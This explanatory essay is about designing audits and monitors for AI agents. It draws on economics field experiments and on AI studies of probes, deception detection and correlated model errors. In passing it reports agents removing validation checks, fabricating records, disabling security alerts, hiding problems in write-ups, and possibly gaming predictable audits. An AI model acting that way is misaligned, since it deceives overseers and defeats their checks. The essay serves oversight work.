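Financial auditors have a looser rule. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires some unpredictability in what they test, when they test it and how much they test. Managers who know an auditor's habits can hide a fraud where the auditor never looks. The standard suggests testing accounts that would normally be skipped as too small or too safe, changing the usual timing, using a different sampling method, or visiting a site without warning. The revised version, issued in 2025, keeps the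 requirement and applies to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

ISA 240 requires auditors to make their checks unpredictable, but not to select them at random. An auditor who picks an unlikely warehouse for a surprise stock count may deter fraud but, as with any judgmental sample, can't use the result to estimate fraud at the other warehouses. Choosing at random which of an agent's steps to check lets its supervisor estimate hidden errors. Varying the kind of check, such as rerunning a calculation one month and tracing its data to the source the next, makes it harder for the agent to do well only on what reviewers usually examine. The supervisor should record these changes so that the agent isn't blamed for a rise in detected errors that came from a stricter check.

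### What people do when they expect an audit

An inspection can change how people behave beforehand, because they expect it, or afterwards, because of what they learned or suffered. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) measured the effect of expecting an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Before construction began, Olken told some randomly chosen villages that they would certainly be audited.

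To measure theft without relying on the auditors, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Other surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. The team also built four short test roads to find out how much material is lost without theft, for instance when sand blows off a truck.

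In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the money was missing, compared with 19.2% in the others. Estimates of the reduction range from about 5 to 9 percentage points depending on the statistical method, and Olken settles on about eight.

The threat of an audit seems to have caused the drop in theft. In the audited group, auditors visited some villages during construction and again afterwards, and visited the rest only after the engineers had finished measuring. Theft fell by about the same amount in both sets of villages, so corrections ordered by the auditors can't explain the drop.

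Announced audits worked here, although announced pollution measurements didn't, because the audits covered more. The Indonesian auditors examined the whole project, including its accounts, so officials couldn't move the theft to a part of the road that wasn't inspected. But the auditors didn't check who got the jobs, and villages that expected an audit gave more of them to relatives of project officials.

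Almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for in villages that were certain to be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, and seldom anything that would support a prosecution. Officials had more to fear from the public meeting where the auditors read out their findings. In an earlier version of the study, Olken estimated that only about 6% of the money went missing in audited villages where the village head faced an election within two years.

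An audit cost $335 per village and reduced theft by $468. When Olken also counted villagers' time, the economic cost of raising taxes and the longer life of a better road, the net benefit was about $245. Olken suspects that an audit rate of 25% or 50% would have achieved most of the reduction for much less money, but the experiment didn't test either rate.

An experiment in Brazil comes closer to random audits. In May 2009, the federal audit office told 120 municipalities that it would pick 30 of them at random for an audit in a year's time. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) reports Zamboni and Litschig's finding that the announcement raised the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points and that the share of local purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

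In Indonesia, raising the risk of an audit by 96 percentage points reduced missing money by about 30%. Together, the two experiments fit Olken's guess that the first increases in the audit rate reduce corruption the most. This inference is weak because the countries, penalties and measures of corruption all differed. But the Brazilian result shows that people respond even when an audit is only possible, and before anyone knows who will be picked.

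### What changes after an audit

Between 2003 and February 2015, Brazil's audit office carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities chosen by public lottery. It held the draws in Brasília together with the national lottery. For each audit, 10 to 15 auditors spent a week or two in the municipality examining documents, inspecting public works and checking that services existed. The average chance of selection in any one lottery was 1.3%, but over a mayor's four-year term it was between 8.6% and 26.4%, depending on the state, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*.

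Some municipalities were selected for audit more than once, so Avis and colleagues could compare places undergoing their first audit with places that had been audited before. Chance determined which group a municipality was in, and both groups faced the same risk of a future audit. The previously audited municipalities had 7.9% fewer corrupt acts.

Mayors couldn't know the true risk of another audit, because the number of lotteries varied from one to seven a year with the federal budget. They had to judge the risk from their own experience and other people's. If they had known it, a past audit should have made little difference to them. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5% in municipalities with a local AM radio station and by 10.4% in those with local television, but had no detectable effect in those without local media. Past audits therefore seem to have worked largely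 by changing mayors' expectations of future audits.

Mayors had reason to worry, because a past audit raised the chance of a police operation or a conviction for corruption by about 20%, from a low level. Avis and colleagues fitted a model of how mayors and voters behave, in which fear of legal and similar consequences accounts for 72% of the fall in corruption and elections account for a smaller share. The 72% depends on the model's assumptions in a way that the 7.9% estimate of the fall itself does not.

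The researchers estimated the benefit, including the effect on neighbours, at about R$567,000 a year for each municipality, or $178,000 at J-PAL's exchange rate. To get this figure, they assumed that the money stolen falls in proportion to the number of corrupt acts, which the audits didn't establish.

Past audits had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as forms filled in wrongly or medical supplies stored badly. Officials can decide to steal less, but they can't become competent just by deciding to. Likewise, the prospect of an audit can't make an agent report errors it doesn't know about.

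Inspections can also help people who hadn't noticed a problem. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly picked some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%, and that the improvement appeared to last at least five years. Some firms may have acted because the inspector cited them for a violation, and others because the inspector pointed out a hazard or made them think about safety.

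The researchers took their figures from insurance claims rather than from the injury logs that firms keep for the regulator. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and tell firms to improve them, so a firm can seem to become more dangerous after an inspection only because it has started recording everything. Similarly, if audits persuade an agent to admit its doubts, it flags more steps, and a supervisor who judges it by its flags will conclude that it has got worse.

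Levine calculated that an inspection saved a firm and its insurer about $33,000 in claims over five years. The estimate rises to between $98,000 and $197,000 if each dollar of claims comes with two to five dollars of other costs, a ratio taken from a survey of business executives. Inspected firms were no more likely to close and had no detectable loss of jobs or sales, although the data can't exclude a fall in sales of up to about 8%.

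The firms in the comparison group also knew that an inspector might come. The study therefore measured only the effect of being inspected, and Levine notes that it can't show how the threat of inspection affected firms that weren't. The full benefit of random inspections could be larger than either kind of study finds alone.

### Language models as a source of chance

A supervisor who uses a model to review an agent's work might also let it choose which steps to review, with an instruction such as "check about one step in ten at random". Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether models can follow this kind of instruction. Six models each had to choose between two letters, given the exact probability for each letter. The nine target probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%. Three of the models were small open ones, and three were cheaper models from large companies.

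The table gives the average distance, in percentage points, between the target and how often the model chose the letter. All the models could reason before answering. In the last column, they could also request random numbers from a separate tool.

| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
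| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Without the tool, the models hardly randomised. When the probabilities were unequal, they nearly always picked the more likely letter. A model that always did this would have an average error of at least 15.4 points, so the scores in the middle column are about what a model with no randomness would get. A reviewing model that behaved this way would audit nothing when given a 10% audit rate.

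With the tool, the errors were about as small as the number of trials allows. Even a perfect randomiser would have been off by about 2.5 points in the first three rows and 1.3 points in the others, which had more trials.

When the models could see their earlier choices, they showed a different fault. Told to pick a letter a third of the time, Gemma picked it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. Independent draws would have produced that count in about 12. A reviewer with this habit would roughly keep to its audit rate, but once it had filled its quota, the remaining steps would go unaudited. When the target was one half, most of the models alternated between the letters.

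Access to a random number doesn't help if the model can decide not to use it. Foster also had the models play a game in which each player does best by being unpredictable. Gemma used the random-number tool in 98% of its decisions when the prizes were equal but in only 7% when one prize was larger, apparently because the larger prize made one choice look right. Against four of the six models, an opponent who knew their habits could still earn 4% to 14% more than against ideal play.

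Larger models may do better, but a supervisor doesn't need to find out, because the program that routes the agent's work can make the random draw without involving any model. Foster similarly advises prescribing the probabilities and supplying the randomizing device when the right probabilities are known.

The people who run the agent should also have no control over the random draw, or they could repeat it until it missed the steps they didn't want checked. Brazil deals with this by holding its audit lottery in public. A company could instead give an outside party the secret starting number for its random number generator before the work begins. The outside party could later rerun the draws and confirm that reviewers had checked the selected steps.

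### What an agent may lack

The people in these studies had a lot to lose. An Indonesian village head had to attend a public reading of the auditors' findings and then stand for election among the same neighbours. A Brazilian mayor risked arrest. An AI agent has no standing with neighbours, career or liberty to lose, and how much a penalty matters to it depends on its training.

An AI agent may also have no memory of past audits. The Brazilian mayors became more careful because they remembered an audit or heard about one on the radio. An agent that starts each session afresh can do neither, so it can expect an audit only if its instructions mention one or its training has led it to expect one. The experiments on expectation are therefore a better guide to what an announced audit rate might do than the studies of past audits, though we can't estimate the size of the effect from either.

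The California result applies to AI agents in a different way. A guard fitted to a machine after an inspection protects workers even if no one remembers the inspector. Likewise, a supervisor who finds a recurring error can correct the instructions or the tool, and the correction will last even if the agent doesn't remember or fear the audit.

Predictable audits are more dangerous with agents than with people. To lower pollution for a day, a city has to persuade residents to leave their cars at home and perhaps persuade factories to slow down, whereas an agent could change how it reports its confidence from one step to the next with almost no effort. If it had a reason to do so and could foresee the audits, the resulting bias might be far larger than the 1.6% that Zou measured. No study in this group tested an agent, so the size of that risk is unknown.

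## Checks that do not rely on the agent's own report

An auditor reads randomly chosen steps, but what the auditor finds depends on the evidence available. An auditor who sees only the agent's summary and its reasons for being sure will mostly repeat the agent's judgement with extra effort. To raise the detection probability, d, the auditor needs information that the agent didn't write and can't edit.

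### Third-party records in Danish tax audits

Denmark's tax authority learns about most income from someone other than the taxpayer. Employers report wages and banks report interest, but self-employed people mostly report their own earnings. Henrik Kleven and colleagues studied the difference in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). The authority thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and deliberately did not audit the rest. The auditors found almost no under-reporting of income that a third party had also reported, but substantial under-reporting of income that only the taxpayer had reported.

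The next year, the authority sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters and the earlier audits both led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected income that third parties reported, which needed almost no correction. Kleven and colleagues conclude that Danes evade little tax mainly because they have few chances to get away with it. Real evasion was probably higher than the audits showed, since an auditor can't easily find cash payments that nobody recorded.

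An agent's actions often leave outside records too. If an agent reports that it refunded 40 customers, a program can check the payment provider's log for 40 refunds. Checking every recorded step this way takes almost no effort and leaves reviewers more time for work that has no outside record, such as deciding what a vague request meant.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Reviewers can draw on four main sources besides the agent's report.

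| Evidence | What goes in | What comes out | Confident errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and outside records | The finished work, or logs from the systems it touched | A pass or fail, or a mismatch with the agent's account | Wrong results that no test covers and no log contradicts |
| A second model's reading | The step, its context and sometimes the agent's written reasoning | A verdict or a suspicion score | Errors the second model would also make, or can't see in what it reads |
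| Repeated attempts | The same task, several times | The share of attempts that agree | Mistakes the agent makes every time |
| Internal activity | Numbers from inside the agent's model as it works | A score or a description in words | Errors that leave no sign of doubt, and doubts that the tool can't recognise |

Tests give the clearest results, but they cover only what their writers thought to check. The database query for "quick pit stops", with its invented cut-off, runs without an error and would pass a test written by anyone who had guessed the same cut-off. Agents can also interfere with the tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes audits in which the company's models removed validation checks that blocked their progress. Some also fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A supervisor should therefore keep the tests, and the program that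 runs them, where the agent can't change them.

Logs also need protection against alteration. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites an investigation of one incident that found alterations in about 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated.

A second model can judge work that has no test, and it can read every step. A trusted monitor is often a smaller or older model, which the supervisor considers less likely to deceive but which may also be less able to follow difficult work. The monitor's instructions also matter, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers let fewer bad patches through when told to look for bugs.

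An agent's written reasoning can help a monitor or mislead it. In Epoch AI's test, the agents admitted a problem in their working notes but hid it or played it down in their write-ups, so a monitor that read the notes could have found it. But such notes may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement from Anthropic's team that studies the inner workings of models, warns that more of a model's thinking may happen without appearing in its text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

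### Agreement across repeated attempts

If an agent guesses, it may guess differently next time. A supervisor can run the same task several times and send it to a reviewer when the results disagree. The results first need sorting by meaning, because two correct answers may use different words. If a share pᵢ of the attempts falls into group i, the disagreement among them is

H = −Σ pᵢ × log pᵢ.

This quantity is called semantic entropy. With natural logarithms, ten attempts that all agree give 0, an even split between two answers gives 0.69, and ten different answers give 2.30. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect answers that language models had made up.

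Comparing repeated attempts misses mistakes that the agent makes consistently. In Kalai and colleagues' test of Gemini 3 Pro, comparing two answers removed about two thirds of the wrong ones. Most of the rest remained because the model gave two wrong answers that it classified as the same. An agent that misreads a date format because its instructions are faulty will probably misread it in all ten attempts. Disagreement can also be harmless, as when two attempts at a program use different but equally good designs.

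Repeating an agent's task is harder than repeating a question, because the agent may send the same email ten times. To avoid such effects, the agent needs a copy of its working environment. OpenAI has built a simulated environment of this kind to compare models on real programming tasks. A separate language model imitates the responses of the agent's tools, using a snapshot of the project and a record of the original session, so that an agent can start again from the same point. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in the imitated responses can reveal that the environment is artificial, which may change how the agent behaves.

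### Readings of internal activity

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces a word. A probe is a simple formula that tests for one kind of information in them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains probes with an imaginary model that has three neurons. A researcher runs text about cats in many contexts through the model and averages each neuron's activations, getting, say, 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction that stands for cats.

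To score new text, the researcher multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds the results. Activations of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2 score 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.39, while activations of 0, 0.9 and 0 score 0. A probe for doubt works the same way, except that the researcher builds it by comparing activations on steps that turned out right with those on steps that turned out wrong. Scoring takes very little extra computation, because the model has already produced the activations.

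Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are more open-ended than probes, which find only what they were built to find. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

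The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in another language. A reviewer would not have seen this cause by reading only the model's output.

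This training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, and some contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The method is therefore good for suggesting what to investigate, but a reviewer would still need other evidence before marking a step as wrong.

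Internal readings are also limited by the information in the model's activations, and cannot detect an error that leaves no sign there. The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma's activations, for instance, was only slightly better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

### Asking about belief and commitment separately

A supervisor who can't see inside a model can still ask it how firmly it could defend its answer if challenged, as well as how likely the answer is to be true. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) calls the firmness the model reports "commitment" and the likelihood it reports "belief". The two usually go together in an honest speaker, but a liar may defend a claim strongly without believing it.

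The researchers gave three open models scenarios from three sets of deception tests and asked them to rate, on ten-step scales, how strongly they defended each answer and how much they believed it. In some runs, the instructions asked for a false answer. In others, only the scenario put pressure on the model to mislead. One scenario cast Qwen3-32B as a salesperson advertising a counterfeit luxury item. The model suggested describing the item in ways that evoked luxury brands without naming any. It rated its defence of this answer as very strong, at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its belief in the answer at 0.05.

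Across the models and test sets, average belief in deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12 when the researchers told the models to give false answers, while average commitment was much higher. The researchers could increase commitment by asking for maximum certainty. In one set of tests, this raised Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief in them stayed below 0.1.

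The researchers used AUROC to measure how well low belief identifies deception. AUROC is the share of pairings in which a deceptive answer has a lower reported belief than a non-deceptive one, counting ties as half, so chance gives 0.5. Low belief scored up to 0.99 when the tests included deception that the researchers had requested, and up to 0.89 when nobody had asked for a false answer.

The higher figure pools answers given under different instructions, so it may be inflated by the difference between being told to lie and being told to tell the truth. The comparisons without such instructions are closer to real use, and their results varied. The score for GLM-4.7-Flash on one set of scenarios was only 0.72. Belief was more informative than commitment in all four of the main comparisons of this kind.

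Even a monitor that scores 0.89 would catch only a little over half of deceptive answers, not 89%, at a threshold that wrongly marks 5% of honest ones. This assumes that belief scores for deceptive and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width. In the running example, if an agent knowingly hid its doubts on 130 of its 9,800 unflagged steps, the monitor would mark about 70 of those, along with about 480 honest steps. About one marked step in eight would involve a hidden doubt, compared with one in 75 of all unflagged steps, so the question would still make targeted review much more efficient.

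The model's low belief in its deceptive answers didn't depend entirely on the instructions that produced them. When the researchers showed the model its answer in a fresh conversation, without the original instructions, it still rated deceptive answers it hadn't been told to give far lower than honest ones. A supervisor could use this procedure to ask an agent about its answer separately from the task and from whatever the agent hoped to gain by it.

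The signal weakened or vanished in some models that earlier researchers had trained to answer factual questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models behaved as if they believed the false answers, rating their belief in them at about 0.85 on average. For one of the two, a version of Qwen, neither belief, commitment nor output probabilities separated false answers from true ones much better than chance.

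The belief question would therefore miss the 50 confident errors that come from ignorance, since the agent would honestly report high belief in those steps. If the supervisor used the answers to choose steps for review, an agent that gained by avoiding review would have the same reason to inflate them as to inflate its confidence reports. Asad and colleagues didn't test models trained to inflate their answers.

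Training can also make internal readings less reliable. Asad and colleagues cite 2026 work by Alan Cooney, David Africa and Geoffrey Irving, who found that detectors based on activations and output probabilities did much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. A supervisor who tests a detector only on prompted lies may overestimate how well it would detect dishonest habits learned in training.

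### Monitors in use at OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it reviews the coding agents its staff use. In its December article, the company describes monitoring as a way to find out what goes wrong in real work, where its agents have substantial access to tools and internal systems. In one case, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent thought this included notifications from the company's monitoring, so it disabled security alerts. The agent had misread the instructions, so it may well have reported no doubt.

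The company acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. It also uses auditor agents, which change tasks and environments to find conditions in which a model misbehaves. These searches can expose dangerous behaviour before it happens in real work, but the cases they find can't be used to estimate the error rate for ordinary steps because they are not a random sample.

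Anthropic also runs monitors in production that use readings of its models' internal activity. Lindsey says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The company needs them partly because the trend away from written reasoning makes text-only monitors less useful.

Developers have more experience with probes for misuse by users. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes systems at Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes that use little compute screen the traffic and send suspicious cases to a language model for closer review. Anthropic's system screens for help with weapons of mass destruction, and Google DeepMind's for help with cyberattacks. This arrangement makes it practical to check everything, but its success against misuse is weak evidence that it would catch confident errors. Neither system addresses the possibility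 that a model learns during training to avoid setting off the probe.

### Auditing the steps a monitor passed

A monitor can check every step an agent takes, but it can't measure how many errors it misses. The supervisor can therefore send reviewers the steps that the monitor marked, plus a small random sample of those it passed, and use the sample to estimate how many errors the monitor let through.

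Suppose a monitor reads the 9,800 unflagged steps of the agent that hides its uncertainty. It marks 80% of the 180 wrong steps and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers read all 625 marked steps and, if they miss nothing, find 144 errors. The monitor has passed 9,175 steps, 36 of them wrong. Its miss rate is

errors passed / (errors passed + errors marked) = 36/180 = 20%.

The supervisor doesn't know that 36 errors were missed. If reviewers check 300 of the passed steps at random and find one error, it represents about 31 errors among all the passed steps, and the estimated miss rate is 31/(31 + 144), or about 18%. This happens to be close to the true rate, but because the estimate is based on a single error, its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to 54%.

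A better monitor makes this problem worse, because it leaves fewer errors for the audits to find. Reviewers can address it by combining results over time. Ten such batches would include 3,000 audits of passed steps and turn up about 12 errors, which would narrow the interval to roughly 12% to 31%. This works only if the monitor, the agent and the kind of work stay much the same.

A supervisor could test the monitor more quickly by giving it steps with known errors, but the results may not carry over to real work. OpenAI found that models that think a lot about how someone will grade them respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. The difference could go the other way for another model or another kind of error. Test cases can reveal a bad monitor early, but audits of real steps are needed to estimate how many errors it misses in use.

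### When checkers share a blind spot

All these estimates assume that reviewers can see the errors the monitor missed. Suppose reviewers, like the monitor, miss one error in five. If their misses are unrelated to the monitor's, both miss only about seven of the 180 errors. If they miss exactly the errors the monitor misses, that number rises to 36. Audits of the passed steps then find no errors, no matter how many audits the supervisor orders, and the estimated miss rate is zero.

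Models are likely to share blind spots because they learn from similar data and by similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

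The three models that shared so many wrong predictions in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment also came from different companies. A supervisor who counted them as three independent opinions would have trusted the result far too much.

Choosing a monitor from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but using a different kind of evidence should reduce it more. For example, an auditor can compare the database before and after the agent's work if the monitor reads transcripts, or ask the user what the request meant if the monitor runs the tests. Because these checks take a lot of time and resources, a supervisor who can't run them on every step has reason to run them on a random sample.

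### The limits of human reviewers

People also have blind spots, and relying on AI may make them worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review decades of research on automation and argue that supervising an agent weakens the skills needed to supervise it. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in when it fails.

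Reviewers also take shortcuts that leave them relying on the agent's own account. Experienced developers have assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and that code was correct because it passed the tests. A reviewer who makes these assumptions adds little to an automatic test, since both will miss the same errors. People are also more likely to accept an AI system's answer if they see it before forming their own view.

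The agent's manner can influence auditors too. Asad and colleagues showed people pairs of deceptive answers to the same question. In 78% of comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the answer that the model had reported being more committed to, although they couldn't see its rating. The two answers also differed in wording and content, so the result doesn't prove that commitment itself was persuasive. It is still a good reason for auditors to judge the work before reading the agent's defence of it, the agent's confidence report or the monitor's verdict.

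In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues recommend building deliberate pauses into the agent's interface, rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them chances to keep up their skills. They don't test how well these measures work. Random audits fit some of this advice because reviewers can take their time over them.

Auditing a good agent is monotonous, and a reviewer who finds one error in 300 steps may start approving steps without much thought. If an audit then finds no errors, the agent may have made none or the reviewer may have missed them. A supervisor can tell which is more likely by mixing in steps with known errors. If the reviewer catches 16 of 20, then d, the probability that the reviewer catches an error, is about 0.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. This estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real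 ones. The supervisor should also exclude the planted errors when estimating the agent's error rate.

### Who pays the auditor

A capable reviewer may still have an incentive not to report problems. In Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested an alternative in a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

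Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

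These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because owners could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the random rechecks and how much from the change in who paid.

Reviewers of AI agents can have a similar conflict of interest. A company that sells an agent may also supply the monitor that checks it, and a team with a deadline may choose its own reviewers. Under the Gujarat design, someone outside the team would assign the reviewers, pay them the same whatever they found and have others recheck a random share of their verdicts. With 300 audits, a 20% recheck would cover 60 steps. If a reviewer had approved, without reading them, all 300 steps from the agent that hides its doubts,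 those 60 would have about a two in three chance of containing an error that exposed the reviewer. The recheck should include approved steps, because most false reports from a reviewer who wants to please the team will be approvals.
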